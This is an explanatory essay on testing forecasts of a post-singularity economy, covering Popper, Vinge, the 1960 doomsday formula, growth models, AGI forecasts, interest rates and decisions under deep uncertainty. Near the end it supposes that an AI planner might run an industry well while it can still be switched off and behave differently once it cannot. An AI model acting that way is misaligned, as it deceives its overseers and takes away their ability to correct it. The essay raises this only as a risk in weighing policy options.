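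Invention is the hardest part to include. The current benchmark counts it only as a penalty that a formula assigns to each system. An outside team could hide better production methods in the simulation, such as wider plates that save steel, and let both sides spend resources looking for them. That would test how well each side searches for methods that somebody has already thought of. To go further, researchers could let people propose products that the program doesn't contain, but other people would then have to decide whether they wanted them.

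## Why are forecasts of a post-singularity economy so hard to test?

A better benchmark could compare a planner built on today's AI with a market. But the broadest version of the claim is about an economy after the singularity, and by definition, people living before the singularity can't foresee what follows it. Anyone who forecasts that a planetary plan will replace markets therefore has to weaken either the forecast or that definition.

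### Vinge's wall and Popper's argument

Vinge argued that animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests every change on living animals. People can imagine the result of a plan before they act, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. If machines could do this much faster still, he reasoned, the world would become as different from the human past as people are from other animals. He wrote that science-fiction writers, who had once set their strangest inventions millions of years ahead, now felt "an opaque wall across the future" only decades away. He could offer only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

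Vinge also distinguished a mind that thinks like a person's but faster from a mind that thinks better. He suggested that a dog's mind might not reach one human insight in a thousand years, however fast it ran. A planner that was merely fast would be fairly predictable, because it would resemble an ordinary planning office with far more time. Parson's Max, which has unlimited computing power but no special wisdom, is close to this kind of planner. Max is therefore a poor guide to the better kind of mind, which Vinge thought was the one to consider when guessing about the world after the singularity.

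The philosopher Karl Popper reached a similar conclusion in 1957 without assuming superhuman machines. He argued that new knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover later, because anyone who could state a discovery in advance would already have made it. For example, a person in 1900 who could explain how to make a transistor would have invented it. Popper therefore concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

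According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper distinguished conditional predictions, such as that the price of milk will rise if a drought halves the supply, from prophecies, which are unconditional. Astronomers can prophesy eclipses because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", but a modern society has none of these properties. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, since a trend can stop when the conditions behind it change.

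Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the central step in Popper's argument is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people don't know yet, then nobody knows it yet, but this doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge, or that people can't know some things about the future. The objection is logically correct, but it makes little practical difference because the article also predicts that discoveries nobody can now describe will influence history.

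Popper's argument is narrower than his conclusion suggests, because it rules out only forecasts of developments that depend on new knowledge. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his preface, which allows economists to test theories by predicting what will happen under stated conditions. But a planned economy run by a superintelligence depends on new knowledge more than almost anything else people forecast.

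The argument also applies to the planner. Popper wrote that no predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A five-year plan for an economy full of AI researchers depends on what those researchers will discover during those years. The planner would have to revise the plan as discoveries arrived, and the faster it made discoveries, the sooner its plans would go out of date.

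### Predicting the win without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives a good reply to the claim that nobody can predict a cleverer mind. Yudkowsky can predict that the chess champion Garry Kasparov will win, even though he can't guess Kasparov's next move any better than a weaker grandmaster's. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport can predict with confidence where they will end up, even if she doesn't know where he will turn. She only needs to know that he wants to get her there, drives well enough and knows the city.

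In chess, this kind of prediction comes with numbers. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points a game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91. Players have checked the formula against millions of games, and everyone agrees on what counts as a win. Nobody has such a record for a superintelligence that runs an economy, and people disagree about what winning would mean.

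The system being predicted doesn't need to be very intelligent. One reader of the essay pointed out that you can predict the temperature of a room that has a thermostat without knowing when the heating will switch on. Similarly, engineers can predict that the frequency of the American grid will stay close to 60 cycles a second without knowing which power stations will run tomorrow. In both cases, the forecaster knows the target and has seen the system hit it before.

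Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, describes another limit on forecasting. A beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. A superintelligence in charge of factories and power stations wouldn't be limited in this way, so people may not even know what kinds of action to consider.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the same problem with Vinge on an email list. Hal Finney, a programmer, considered the common comparison that people would understand a posthuman mind as little as insects understand people. He noted that a butterfly avoids large animals, which works quite well against people with nets, although the butterfly has no idea why anyone would want to catch it. People might likewise predict a few simple things about a superintelligence without understanding its reasons.

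Some economic claims should hold even if we can't predict a superintelligent planner's methods. A message will still need at least 0.04 seconds to cross the Earth, unless physicists are badly wrong about light. If 1,000 families want one of 100 houses on a quiet lake, 900 will still go without. Arrow's theorem will still hold for any planner that combines rankings under his five conditions. And if a planner is trying to get more vaccine from the same budget and is much better than people at finding ways to do it, it will probably succeed, by some method that nobody can describe today.

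The claim that a superintelligence will replace markets with a central plan is much harder to defend, because a plan is only one possible means to an aim. A superintelligence that wanted people to live well might use a plan, a market or some arrangement nobody has thought of. To predict a plan, a forecaster would need to rule out the alternatives, for instance by showing that no market could achieve the aim. Advocates of planning haven't shown this even for today's economy.

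### What gets in the way of a test?

Even for forecasts that predict only outcomes, evidence is hard to collect, partly because there are no comparable past cases. Economists can compare hundreds of recessions, but there is only one world economy, and it has never contained a superintelligence. Every economic plan tried so far was far smaller than a planetary one. The closest precedents for a change this big are the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and neither replaced exchange with a plan.

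A vague forecast is consistent with almost any result. In the 1998 debate, Vinge reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues, and the progress it brings would be harder to understand than past advances. He said this left the world afterwards "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson had been trying to pin the argument down, but he gave up and complained that it amounted to saying that big changes will come when superhumans do. One other participant thought the singularity had already happened, because companies can make things that no single person understands. Another thought it never would, because it moves away like a horizon as people approach it.

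The word "singularity" is no clearer now. The founders of the payments company Stripe date the singularity from 1 January 2026, and in October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that it had begun that year. If they are right, and governments are still drawing up budgets for 2027, the word no longer means a point past which people can't predict the future. "Planned economy" is just as vague. Jack Ma's forecast could come true if quotas returned, or if companies such as Amazon merely got better at managing their stock.

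Forecasts are also hard to test when they assume the planner has whatever abilities it needs. If someone objects that a planner can't collect local knowledge, an advocate can reply that a superintelligence could. Cosmos Institute complains that this reverses the burden of proof, since critics then have to prove that no machine could have whatever ability the advocate names. It accepts thought experiments that grant one or two premises, but thinks each additional premise makes them less valuable.

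Some arithmetic supports that complaint. A planetary plan that outdoes markets depends on six assumptions, from continuing scarcity to a single planner. If each had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance that all six hold would be only about 26%. The true figure could be higher, because one very capable system might supply several of them at once. But a forecaster who assumes a machine that can do everything never estimates this probability. The 2026 benchmark has the same flaw, because its code fixed the planner's rights violations at zero instead of estimating them.

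Failed tests can also be explained away. In a criticism of Popper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Imre Lakatos asked what would have happened if astronomers hadn't found Neptune where Newton's theory predicted. They would have kept the theory, and could have blamed the telescope, the atmosphere or a cloud of asteroids. If an AI planner does badly, its supporters can say the AI wasn't clever enough yet, and if a market does badly, its supporters can blame the government. These explanations are sometimes right, so the only protection is to agree beforehand which results would count against a forecast.

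Forecasts with distant dates can't be checked until few people remember them. Good wrote in 1965 that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the 20th century, and they didn't. By 1993 the writer Charles Platt had noticed that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years predicting such machines within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates. His range ends in 2030, as does the hundred-year period of Keynes's forecast. Musk's forecast about money can be checked in 2036 and Ma's about planning around 2046. Until then, interest rates can give some indication of what investors expect, but not of whether they are right.

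Lastly, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If dairy owners hear that a planner will soon take over all herds, they may stop buying calves. Milk becomes scarce, and politicians use the shortage to justify bringing in the planner. The forecast would have come true partly because people believed it. It could also defeat itself, if the same owners funded a successful campaign against the planner. Prices, investment and votes all shift with people's expectations. Cosmos Institute argues that these expectations are part of the economy and change whenever someone observes it or intervenes, so a planner has no fixed economy to model. That is too strong, since dairies and power stations stay where they are whatever people expect.

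### The doomsday formula of 1960

One forecast of a singularity has nearly reached its date. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) predicted that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia".

Von Foerster and his two colleagues worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They began with the usual model, in which a population with unlimited food grows at a constant rate and so doubles at regular intervals. Biologists usually adjust this model by assuming that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster's group assumed the opposite for people. They argued that because people can communicate and cooperate, a larger population is better at overcoming nature and so grows at a faster rate.

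If the growth rate rises roughly in proportion to the population, each doubling takes about half of the time that is left. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next doublings were due around 1993, 2010, 2018 and 2023. Infinitely many doublings fit in before the final date. To find that date, the authors fitted the model to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The result was

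N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99,

with a typical error of about 7% and a margin of five and a half years on the date.

The formula did well for several decades:

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | 1.8% |
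| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

The formula gives a population of 2.8 billion for 1960, when the true figure was about 3 billion. The mathematician Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the real population was still above the formula's prediction in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. For 7 October 2026, 37 days before that date, the formula gives about 1.7 trillion people, but the actual population is about 8.3 billion.

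The formula assumed that population growth speeds up as the population rises, but growth had been slowing since around 1970, and by 1990 it was a third lower than the formula required. The total population still seemed to fit the forecast in 1990, so checking whether growth was speeding up would have exposed the problem decades before checking the total did. Forecasts of an AI economy can be tested in the same way, by checking whether the process that is supposed to produce the result has started.

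Von Foerster and colleagues offered a sort of track record for their method. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But they measured these errors against the formula's own doomsday date, so the calculation shows only that the estimate converged as more data came in, which could happen even if doomsday never comes. The formula also put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe. The researchers treated this as a joke about the past, but it is also evidence that the formula can fail outside the range of its data.

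It is hard to say exactly what the failure refutes. The forecast was conditional on the population continuing to grow as it had, and growth slowed instead. The article in *Science* was also meant to help prevent what it predicted. It called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, which would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half. Women had around five children each in the early 1960s and have between two and three now. Lower child mortality, schooling and contraception probably explain most of that decline and the article very little, but we can't observe what would have happened without it.

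### Can growth curves date the next jump?

The feedback loop that von Foerster and colleagues described stopped because people chose to have fewer children as they grew richer. Economists who expect explosive growth from AI think machines could restart it, since companies can build more AI workers whenever doing so is profitable. This possibility makes long-run growth curves worth studying again.

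In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) fits two million years of world output with three periods of steady growth, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. The economy grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and its growth rate was about a hundred times higher than in the period before. If the pattern continued, an economy that now doubles every 15 years would start doubling every 55 days, or growing about a hundredfold in a year. If energy use kept pace, in less than two years it would match the rate at which the Earth absorbs energy from sunlight.

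The pattern also suggests when the next period might begin. At one doubling every 15 years, output takes about 120 years to grow 300-fold, and the industrial period has already lasted at least a century. Hanson concludes that a new period might begin within the next hundred years, though he says the data only "weakly" suggest it. *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* quotes his main condition, that a new transition would have to resemble the old ones. There are only two transitions between the three periods, so the forecast extrapolates from two events.

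The predicted date depends heavily on the model. In an essay dated 1 June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson expected the change in about 150 years. Four days later, in a message titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he wrote that it might come within 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The estimates differed because he was describing a different model, not because he had learned anything dramatic about the world economy.

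In 2020 David Roodman, then a senior adviser at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, published a more elaborate model in which chance affects growth at every step, so a plague or a burst of invention alters all later growth. Earlier models mostly drew a smooth curve through the data and treated misses as noise. Fitted to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman's model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman doesn't believe that output can be infinite. He takes the result as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as natural resources, and that the world economy may be less stable than a century of steady growth makes it look. Growth in recent decades has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment, but accepts that nobody can be sure this one will.

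A model that explicitly includes random variation is easier to test than a smooth curve. In a discussion of Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one modeller explained that any curve fits the data if the errors can be any size. A proper model has to specify how large the errors should be, so that some data would be very surprising if the model were true. But the modeller doubted that the extra mathematics adds much, because the data are so bad. Nobody measured output for most of the two million years the data cover. Hanson explains that his figures, adapted from the economist Brad De Long, use population estimates to fill the gap. Curves fitted to these figures therefore partly repeat von Foerster's population curve, with older and rougher guesses added.

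*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), argues, without choosing among the curves, that 120 years of steady growth aren't enough to rule out another change, because growth has sped up before for reasons nobody fully understands. A crude rule from Laplace gives a rough probability of a break with steady growth. If something hasn't happened in n years and you know nothing else about it, the chance that it won't happen in the next m years is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). With 120 years behind us and 74 to go until 2100, that is 121/195, or 62%, which leaves a 38% chance of a break this century. But the break could just as well be a slowdown, and the rule leaves out the other things people know about growth.

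The report also lists objections, some of which can serve as tests. Growth of 30% a year is far outside anything on record, and models that predict it often eventually predict infinite output, which is impossible. Explosive growth should appear in some part of the economy before the whole. Computing power has grown very quickly for decades, but the rest of the economy hasn't followed.

### How far ahead can forecasters see?

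In the best-known work on the accuracy of expert forecasts, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of experts' predictions about politics and economics over about twenty years. On average, the experts did no better than simple rules such as assuming no change, and their accuracy fell towards chance for predictions about five years ahead. In later forecasting tournaments, the best forecasters, whom he called superforecasters, did much better, but mostly on questions that resolved within about a year.

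Tetlock and three co-authors have since scored a rare set of long-range forecasts, which experts made in 1988 and 1997 for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions were about things that change slowly, which gave the experts a fair chance. Specialists beat non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. So expertise can improve forecasts made decades ahead, at least on narrow questions about a process with known steps. Building a bomb takes a reactor or enrichment plant, money and years of work, all of which leave signs. It's less clear what signs would precede a planned world economy.

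In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed past attempts to forecast ten years or more ahead and concluded that nobody knows how well people can do it. Old forecasts are often too imprecise to score and rarely come with probabilities, and researchers have seldom compared their accuracy with that of a simple rule. Forecasters of a post-singularity economy therefore can't point to a record that would justify trusting them, although studies haven't shown that long-range forecasting is impossible.

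Forecasters don't even agree on when the AI would arrive. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported its expert panel's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The institute used a stricter definition, requiring the AI to beat all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such an AI exists before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%.

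The typical forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Clark, using a different definition, gave a probability of about 60% that an AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from these differences in definition, so the forecasters may disagree less than the dates suggest. The institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But none of these forecasts covers how the economy will work afterwards, so someone could correctly predict the month AGI arrives without knowing whether a plan or a market will allocate goods.

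### What people can test now

People can test parts of the claim without waiting for a superintelligence. A failure with today's AI is stronger evidence against some parts than others. If an AI shopkeeper gives away its stock, a better model may fix that. But a better model wouldn't remove the ratchet effect, which gives managers a reason to hide how much they can produce. Even if every part passed its test, that wouldn't show that anyone will adopt a planetary plan.

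| Part of the claim | Evidence so far | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Important resources stay scarce, so there is something to plan | Demand from data centres has helped to push up the price of power capacity | Computing power, electricity and city land all become nearly free, and nobody needs to ration them |
| AI makes the economy grow explosively | World output grows by about 3% a year | AI can do most jobs cheaply for a decade, but growth stays near 3% |
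| A computer can plan a whole economy in detail | Computers add up the inputs for thousands of sectors in under a second, but researchers have computed optimal plans only for small test economies | With real data on places, dates and indivisible projects, conditions change before the computer finishes a usable plan |
| A central planner can obtain local knowledge | American retail has become more concentrated, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's theory predicts | Firms with the best AI leave more decisions to local managers and do better than firms that centralise |
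| Participants report honestly | People hide their capacity in experiments, and AI sellers have kept prices high | AI managers understate their capacity whenever a high figure would raise their targets, even under inspection |
| A planner can discover new products | Nobody has run a fair comparison | With equal budgets, independent investors find more products that people go on using |
| People accept the plan's aim | Players voted for an AI's sharing rule in a short game with small stakes | People leave a planned system, or vote to overrule it, once it costs them something |
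| One planner ends up in control | Several companies and countries have advanced AI | Rivals stay close behind the leader even when AI does most AI research |
| A plan does better than a market | A planner beat a very weak simulated market in the 2026 benchmark | With the same information and physical limits on both sides, the market does better by most measures |

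## How does belief in an unforeseeable future change decisions made today?

People already act on forecasts about life after a singularity, though nobody can yet check them. In February 2026 the research firm Citrini published an essay written as a memo from June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers stop spending, and the companies respond by buying still more AI. The essay spread widely and share prices fell at around the same time, as Mercatus Center's interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) recounts, and some people blamed the essay for the fall. Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, doubts this scenario because whatever workers no longer earn goes to somebody else who can spend it.

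Share prices move for many reasons, so the episode is weak evidence. Government bonds are better evidence because economists have worked out what should happen to them if investors expect AI to change everything.

### Why boom and ruin should both raise interest rates

People save to have money when they will need it more, so they have less reason to save if they expect to be far richer in ten years, and almost none if they expect to be dead by then. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, conclude that investors who expected either explosive growth or human extinction would save less, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money.

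Suppose Ana spends 50,000 dollars this year and expects to spend 30% more, or 65,000, next year. With logarithmic utility, the welfare she gets from an extra dollar is inversely proportional to her spending, so a dollar next year is worth 50,000/65,000, or 77 cents, to her now. She won't lend a dollar unless she gets back 1.30 after inflation. If she also discounts next year's welfare by 1% because she is impatient, she wants 1.31, which is an interest rate of about 31%. If she expects her spending to grow by 2% instead, a rate of about 3% is enough.

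The general formula, which economists call the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + g/σ,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and σ measures how readily people shift spending from one year to another. With logarithmic utility, σ is 1.

The risk of extinction works like extra impatience. If growth is 2% but there is a 10% chance each year that everyone dies, Ana has a 90% chance of being alive to enjoy the repayment a year later, so she wants about 14% interest.

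Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth, using survey data from 89 countries, and found that rates tend to be higher where and when forecasters expect more growth. The forecasters never expected growth anywhere near 30%, so the data support the direction of the effect much more than its size. When the three first published the argument as a blog post in January 2023, real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so they concluded that either advanced AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong about it. On 31 March 2026 Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within the normal range.

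A rate that low is better evidence that investors aren't confident of a growth explosion than that they think one is impossible. Suppose investors are sure that growth will be 2% a year for the next 20 years, and think there is a 10% chance that it will then be 30% a year for ten years. Under the Ramsey rule, a promise of one dollar in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today if growth stays slow and about 4 cents if it explodes. The probability-weighted average is 37 cents, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 3.3% instead of 3%. Even a 50% chance of an explosion raises the rate only to 5.1%, because most of the promise's value today comes from the slow-growth case, in which an extra dollar will be worth more to investors.

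Some expectations would leave rates unchanged or lower them. People who can't tell whether they will be rich or poor tend to save more as a precaution. In the version of the rule that allows for this, uncertainty lowers the rate by half the variance of growth, assuming logarithmic utility. If investors expect 5% growth with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the rate falls from 6% to 4%. So investors should accept less interest if the future only becomes harder to predict, even though they should demand more if they expect a boom.

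Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues allow for one such case, where growth brings new goods. If AI leads to a cure for ageing that nobody can buy today, a dollar may be worth more to a rich person in 2050 than to a poorer one now, and expecting growth would then give people no reason to save less. Interest rates would also stay the same if people cared only about how their spending compared with everyone else's.

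### What bond investors did

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) looked at what happened to American government bonds when AI companies released major new models. The first version covered 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 version covers 30, from November 2022 to December 2025, for models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

A bond's yield is the yearly return that somebody gets by buying it at today's price and keeping it until it matures. If the releases had convinced investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen. They fell. At some maturities the average fall was more than 0.1 percentage points, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. (MIT Sloan's article says that bond prices fell, but when yields fall, prices rise.)

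To test whether chance could explain the fall in yields, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of fake release dates from the same years and measured how yields changed around them. With 15 trading days on each side of a release and a correction for testing many bonds at once, chance alone would produce a change as large as the real one about 4% of the time. With 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%. This is fairly good evidence that yields fell, but weaker evidence that the fall lasted.

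The typical Metaculus forecast of when general AI would arrive moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly only around the releases that moved the forecast earlier. This makes it more likely that AI news caused the fall, although some of the results lose statistical significance if two or three well-chosen dates are left out.

It is much harder to tell what investors were thinking. Under the simplest model, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or post-scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the growth figure adds up to nearly 1.5 points, which would be a remarkable loss of confidence in the American economy during an AI boom. Andrews and Farboodi find these figures surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

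If AI enriches shareholders and makes wages less valuable, savers who depend on wages may want safe bonds more, even while the economy speeds up. In the economist Caleb Maresca's model of this, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans drops almost to zero (abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). The economist Scott Sumner doesn't find the assumptions about income in such models plausible.

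Another explanation is that faster growth would bring in more taxes and make American government debt safer. If so, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around the releases, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in it. They found none in Nvidia's share price either, which is odd if the releases changed investors' minds about AI, because several of the companies use Nvidia's chips. Another puzzle is that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run (Björkegren, 2025, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*).

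Investors seem to react to AI news, but several different beliefs would produce the same fall in yields. The fall therefore can't prove that a boom is coming, or that it isn't.

### Saving, study and the climate

Musk has turned a forecast of plenty into advice about household saving. "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," he said on a podcast in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Predicts Saving for Retirement Would Be Irrelevant in 10-20 Years* reports that he said saving would be unnecessary if his predictions came true. By June, the flotation of SpaceX had made him the world's first trillionaire (Rogelberg, 2026). Unlike most of his listeners, he can afford not to save for retirement even if his predictions are wrong.

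People who expect the opposite future sometimes reach the same decision. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless its development stops, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he didn't pay into his retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. By contrast, Schrager (2026), who calls herself an AI optimist in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, sees optimism as a reason to invest. She owns shares in an index fund, which should gain value if AI makes companies more profitable.

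These are individuals, and there is little evidence so far that households in general save less because of AI. Evidence about decisions to study is equally limited. *Forbes* reported in August 2025 that a student had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared that AI might kill her before she graduated. She went to work for an organisation that tries to reduce the danger, so she had not concluded that she could do nothing about it. Other people give up on long degrees because they expect AI to do the work better by the time they finish.

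A degree can be worth taking even if AI might make it useless. Suppose a nursing degree normally brings benefits worth twice its full cost, including the wages students give up. It still pays on average as long as the chance that AI makes it worthless is below 50%. A degree that normally brings only a tenth more than it costs stops paying once that chance passes about 9%. Belief in a coming upheaval should therefore put people off marginal courses long before it puts them off valuable ones. It should also make shorter courses, and those that students can interrupt, more attractive.

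Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, applied similar reasoning to the climate in October 2024. According to ITPro, an interviewer asked him whether the world could meet AI's demand for energy and still reach its climate goals. Schmidt answered that "we're not going to hit the climate goals anyway", because people weren't organised to do it, and said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. He expected firms to use energy efficiently in any case, to avoid large power bills, but Business Insider quotes him as saying that conservation wouldn't be enough.

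In *Eric Schmidt’s Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus points out that Schmidt has a large stake in AI companies and asks whether AI is valuable enough to society to justify the bet. Elsayed-Ali (2025) contrasts such optimism with the rise in emissions at Google (48%) and Microsoft (29%).

Even if Schmidt's gloomy forecast is right, it doesn't justify the bet. Missing a climate goal by a little does less harm than missing it by a lot. Much of the carbon dioxide emitted now will stay in the air for centuries, so if the bet on AI fails, nobody can cheaply undo the delay. The obstacle Schmidt names is a lack of organisation. AI could help by making clean power so cheap that countries need less persuading, but somebody would still have to build the factories and power lines. A government can also pursue both approaches at once, by paying for AI research on better batteries while taxing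 coal.

### Does an unforeseeable future make planning pointless?

A simple model of saving shows how much reason people have not to prepare for a singularity if nobody can know what follows it.

Suppose Ana's life has two periods of equal length. She earns money in the first and lives on her savings in the second. Her savings earn no interest, she isn't impatient, and her welfare in each period is the logarithm of what she spends. Her total welfare is highest when she spends the same amount in both periods, so she saves half her income.

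Now suppose there is a chance p that her savings won't matter, either because everything has become free or because everyone is dead. She then chooses s to maximise

log(1 − s) + (1 − p) log s.

At the best choice, another dollar saved costs her as much welfare now as it can be expected to add later, which gives

s = (1 − p)/(2 − p).

With p at 30%, she saves 0.7/1.7, or 41% of her income. With p at 90%, she still saves 9%. She saves nothing only if she is certain that savings won't matter, and someone who says the future can't be foreseen can't consistently be certain of that.

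In the model, if she saves 41% of her income and the money turns out to be useless, she has lived on 59% when she could have spent it all, but if she saves nothing and turns out to need the money, she has nothing to live on.

AI can even be a reason to save more. Suppose Ana expects to earn the same wage in each of two periods, so she has no need to save. If she then sees a 30% chance that AI will take away her second wage while her savings keep their value, she does best to save 32% of her first wage. If she also sees a 30% chance that savings won't matter at all, leaving a 40% chance that life goes on as before, she should still save 28%.

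Maresca (2025) studies this motive across a whole economy. If households expect income from AI to go to those who already own wealth, they have a reason to build up wealth before AI arrives, and they accept a lower return on productive investments to do so. This fits Restrepo's model, in which owners of computers end up with nearly all income. Ana could still lose her savings if a government seizes them or AI ruins the companies she has invested in, so it would be wise to spread them widely.

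### One public choice

The savings model weights each future by its probability and by how much the decision matters in that future. This works well when people roughly agree on the probabilities, but they don't agree on them for superintelligence. Researchers use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people can't agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed a way to choose policies under deep uncertainty. A computer runs a policy through a very large number of possible futures, and analysts look for those in which it does badly. They then revise the policy to guard against those failures and test it again. They want a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it is the best in none. One way to measure this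 is regret, the gap between a policy's performance in a given future and that of the best policy for that future.

Suppose a country has to decide whether to hand its whole economy to an AI planner. This would mean dismantling its price system and its dispersed ownership, in which many independent people and firms own the farms, factories and machines. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for three policies in three possible futures.

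| Policy | The planner would work well | The planner would fail, or serve only its owners | Markets would give a few AI owners nearly all income | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace markets with the planner | 100 | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Keep markets as they are | 60 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| Keep markets, spread ownership and test planning in some industries | 85 | 55 | 60 | 15 |

The mixed policy never scores best, but it is never more than 15 points behind the best policy. Even if all its scores were 30 points lower, its largest shortfall would still be smaller than that of any other policy. Leaving markets exactly as they are comes out no safer than abolishing them, because prices don't protect people who have nothing to sell and own no shares.

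This method ignores how likely each future is, so one far-fetched disaster can decide the result. It also depends on which futures the analysts think of, and the most important future after a singularity may be one that no one has thought of. The method is most useful for finding the conditions under which a favourite policy fails, which its supporters may not have looked for.

### Steps that nobody can take back

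In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied choices such as whether to build on wild land. Builders who wait can still build later, but they can't bring the wilderness back once they've built. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people expect to learn more, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

If the country gives the planner an 80% chance of working well and a 20% chance of failing, then using the scores from the table, replacing markets averages 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82 per decade, compared with 60 for keeping them. Over five decades that is 410 against 300, so replacing them now looks like an easy decision.

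But suppose the country could keep its markets for one decade and learn from trials whether the planner works. It would score 60 in the first decade. In each of the other four, it would have an 80% chance of a good planner and a 20% chance of keeping its markets, for an expected score of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92. The expected total is 60 + 4 × 92 = 428, so waiting is better even though the country thinks the planner will probably work.

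Waiting is the better choice in this example because the move to planning would be hard to reverse. If the country could easily go back to markets, it should start at once, because it would score 82 in the first decade and 92 in each of the others, for a total of 450. The choice also depends on confidence in the plan, since waiting is better only if the chance of failure is above about 14%.

Chow and colleagues cite a related result by Acemoglu and fellow economist Todd Lensman on technologies that might cause a disaster. If a society can't undo the adoption of such a technology, it should adopt it gradually and see what happens.

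Waiting can do more harm than the example suggests. If a planner would have ended hunger, a ten-year delay means ten more years of hunger. Governments may also learn too little from the trials, because an AI that runs one industry well while they can still switch it off may behave differently once they can't. The alternative to a planner can also become irreversible. A few companies might buy most of the land and computing power during the decade, and voters might then be unable to spread ownership.

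### Could early choices become permanent?

Poland and Estonia went back to markets after 1989 and are now much richer. Russia also went back, but its output fell by about 40% in the 1990s, and a handful of businessmen gained control of many of its largest companies. The return could be very damaging, partly because people had to rebuild courts, banks and commercial habits as well as prices. They could copy the prices and laws of countries that had never given up markets, but after a planetary plan there would be no such countries.

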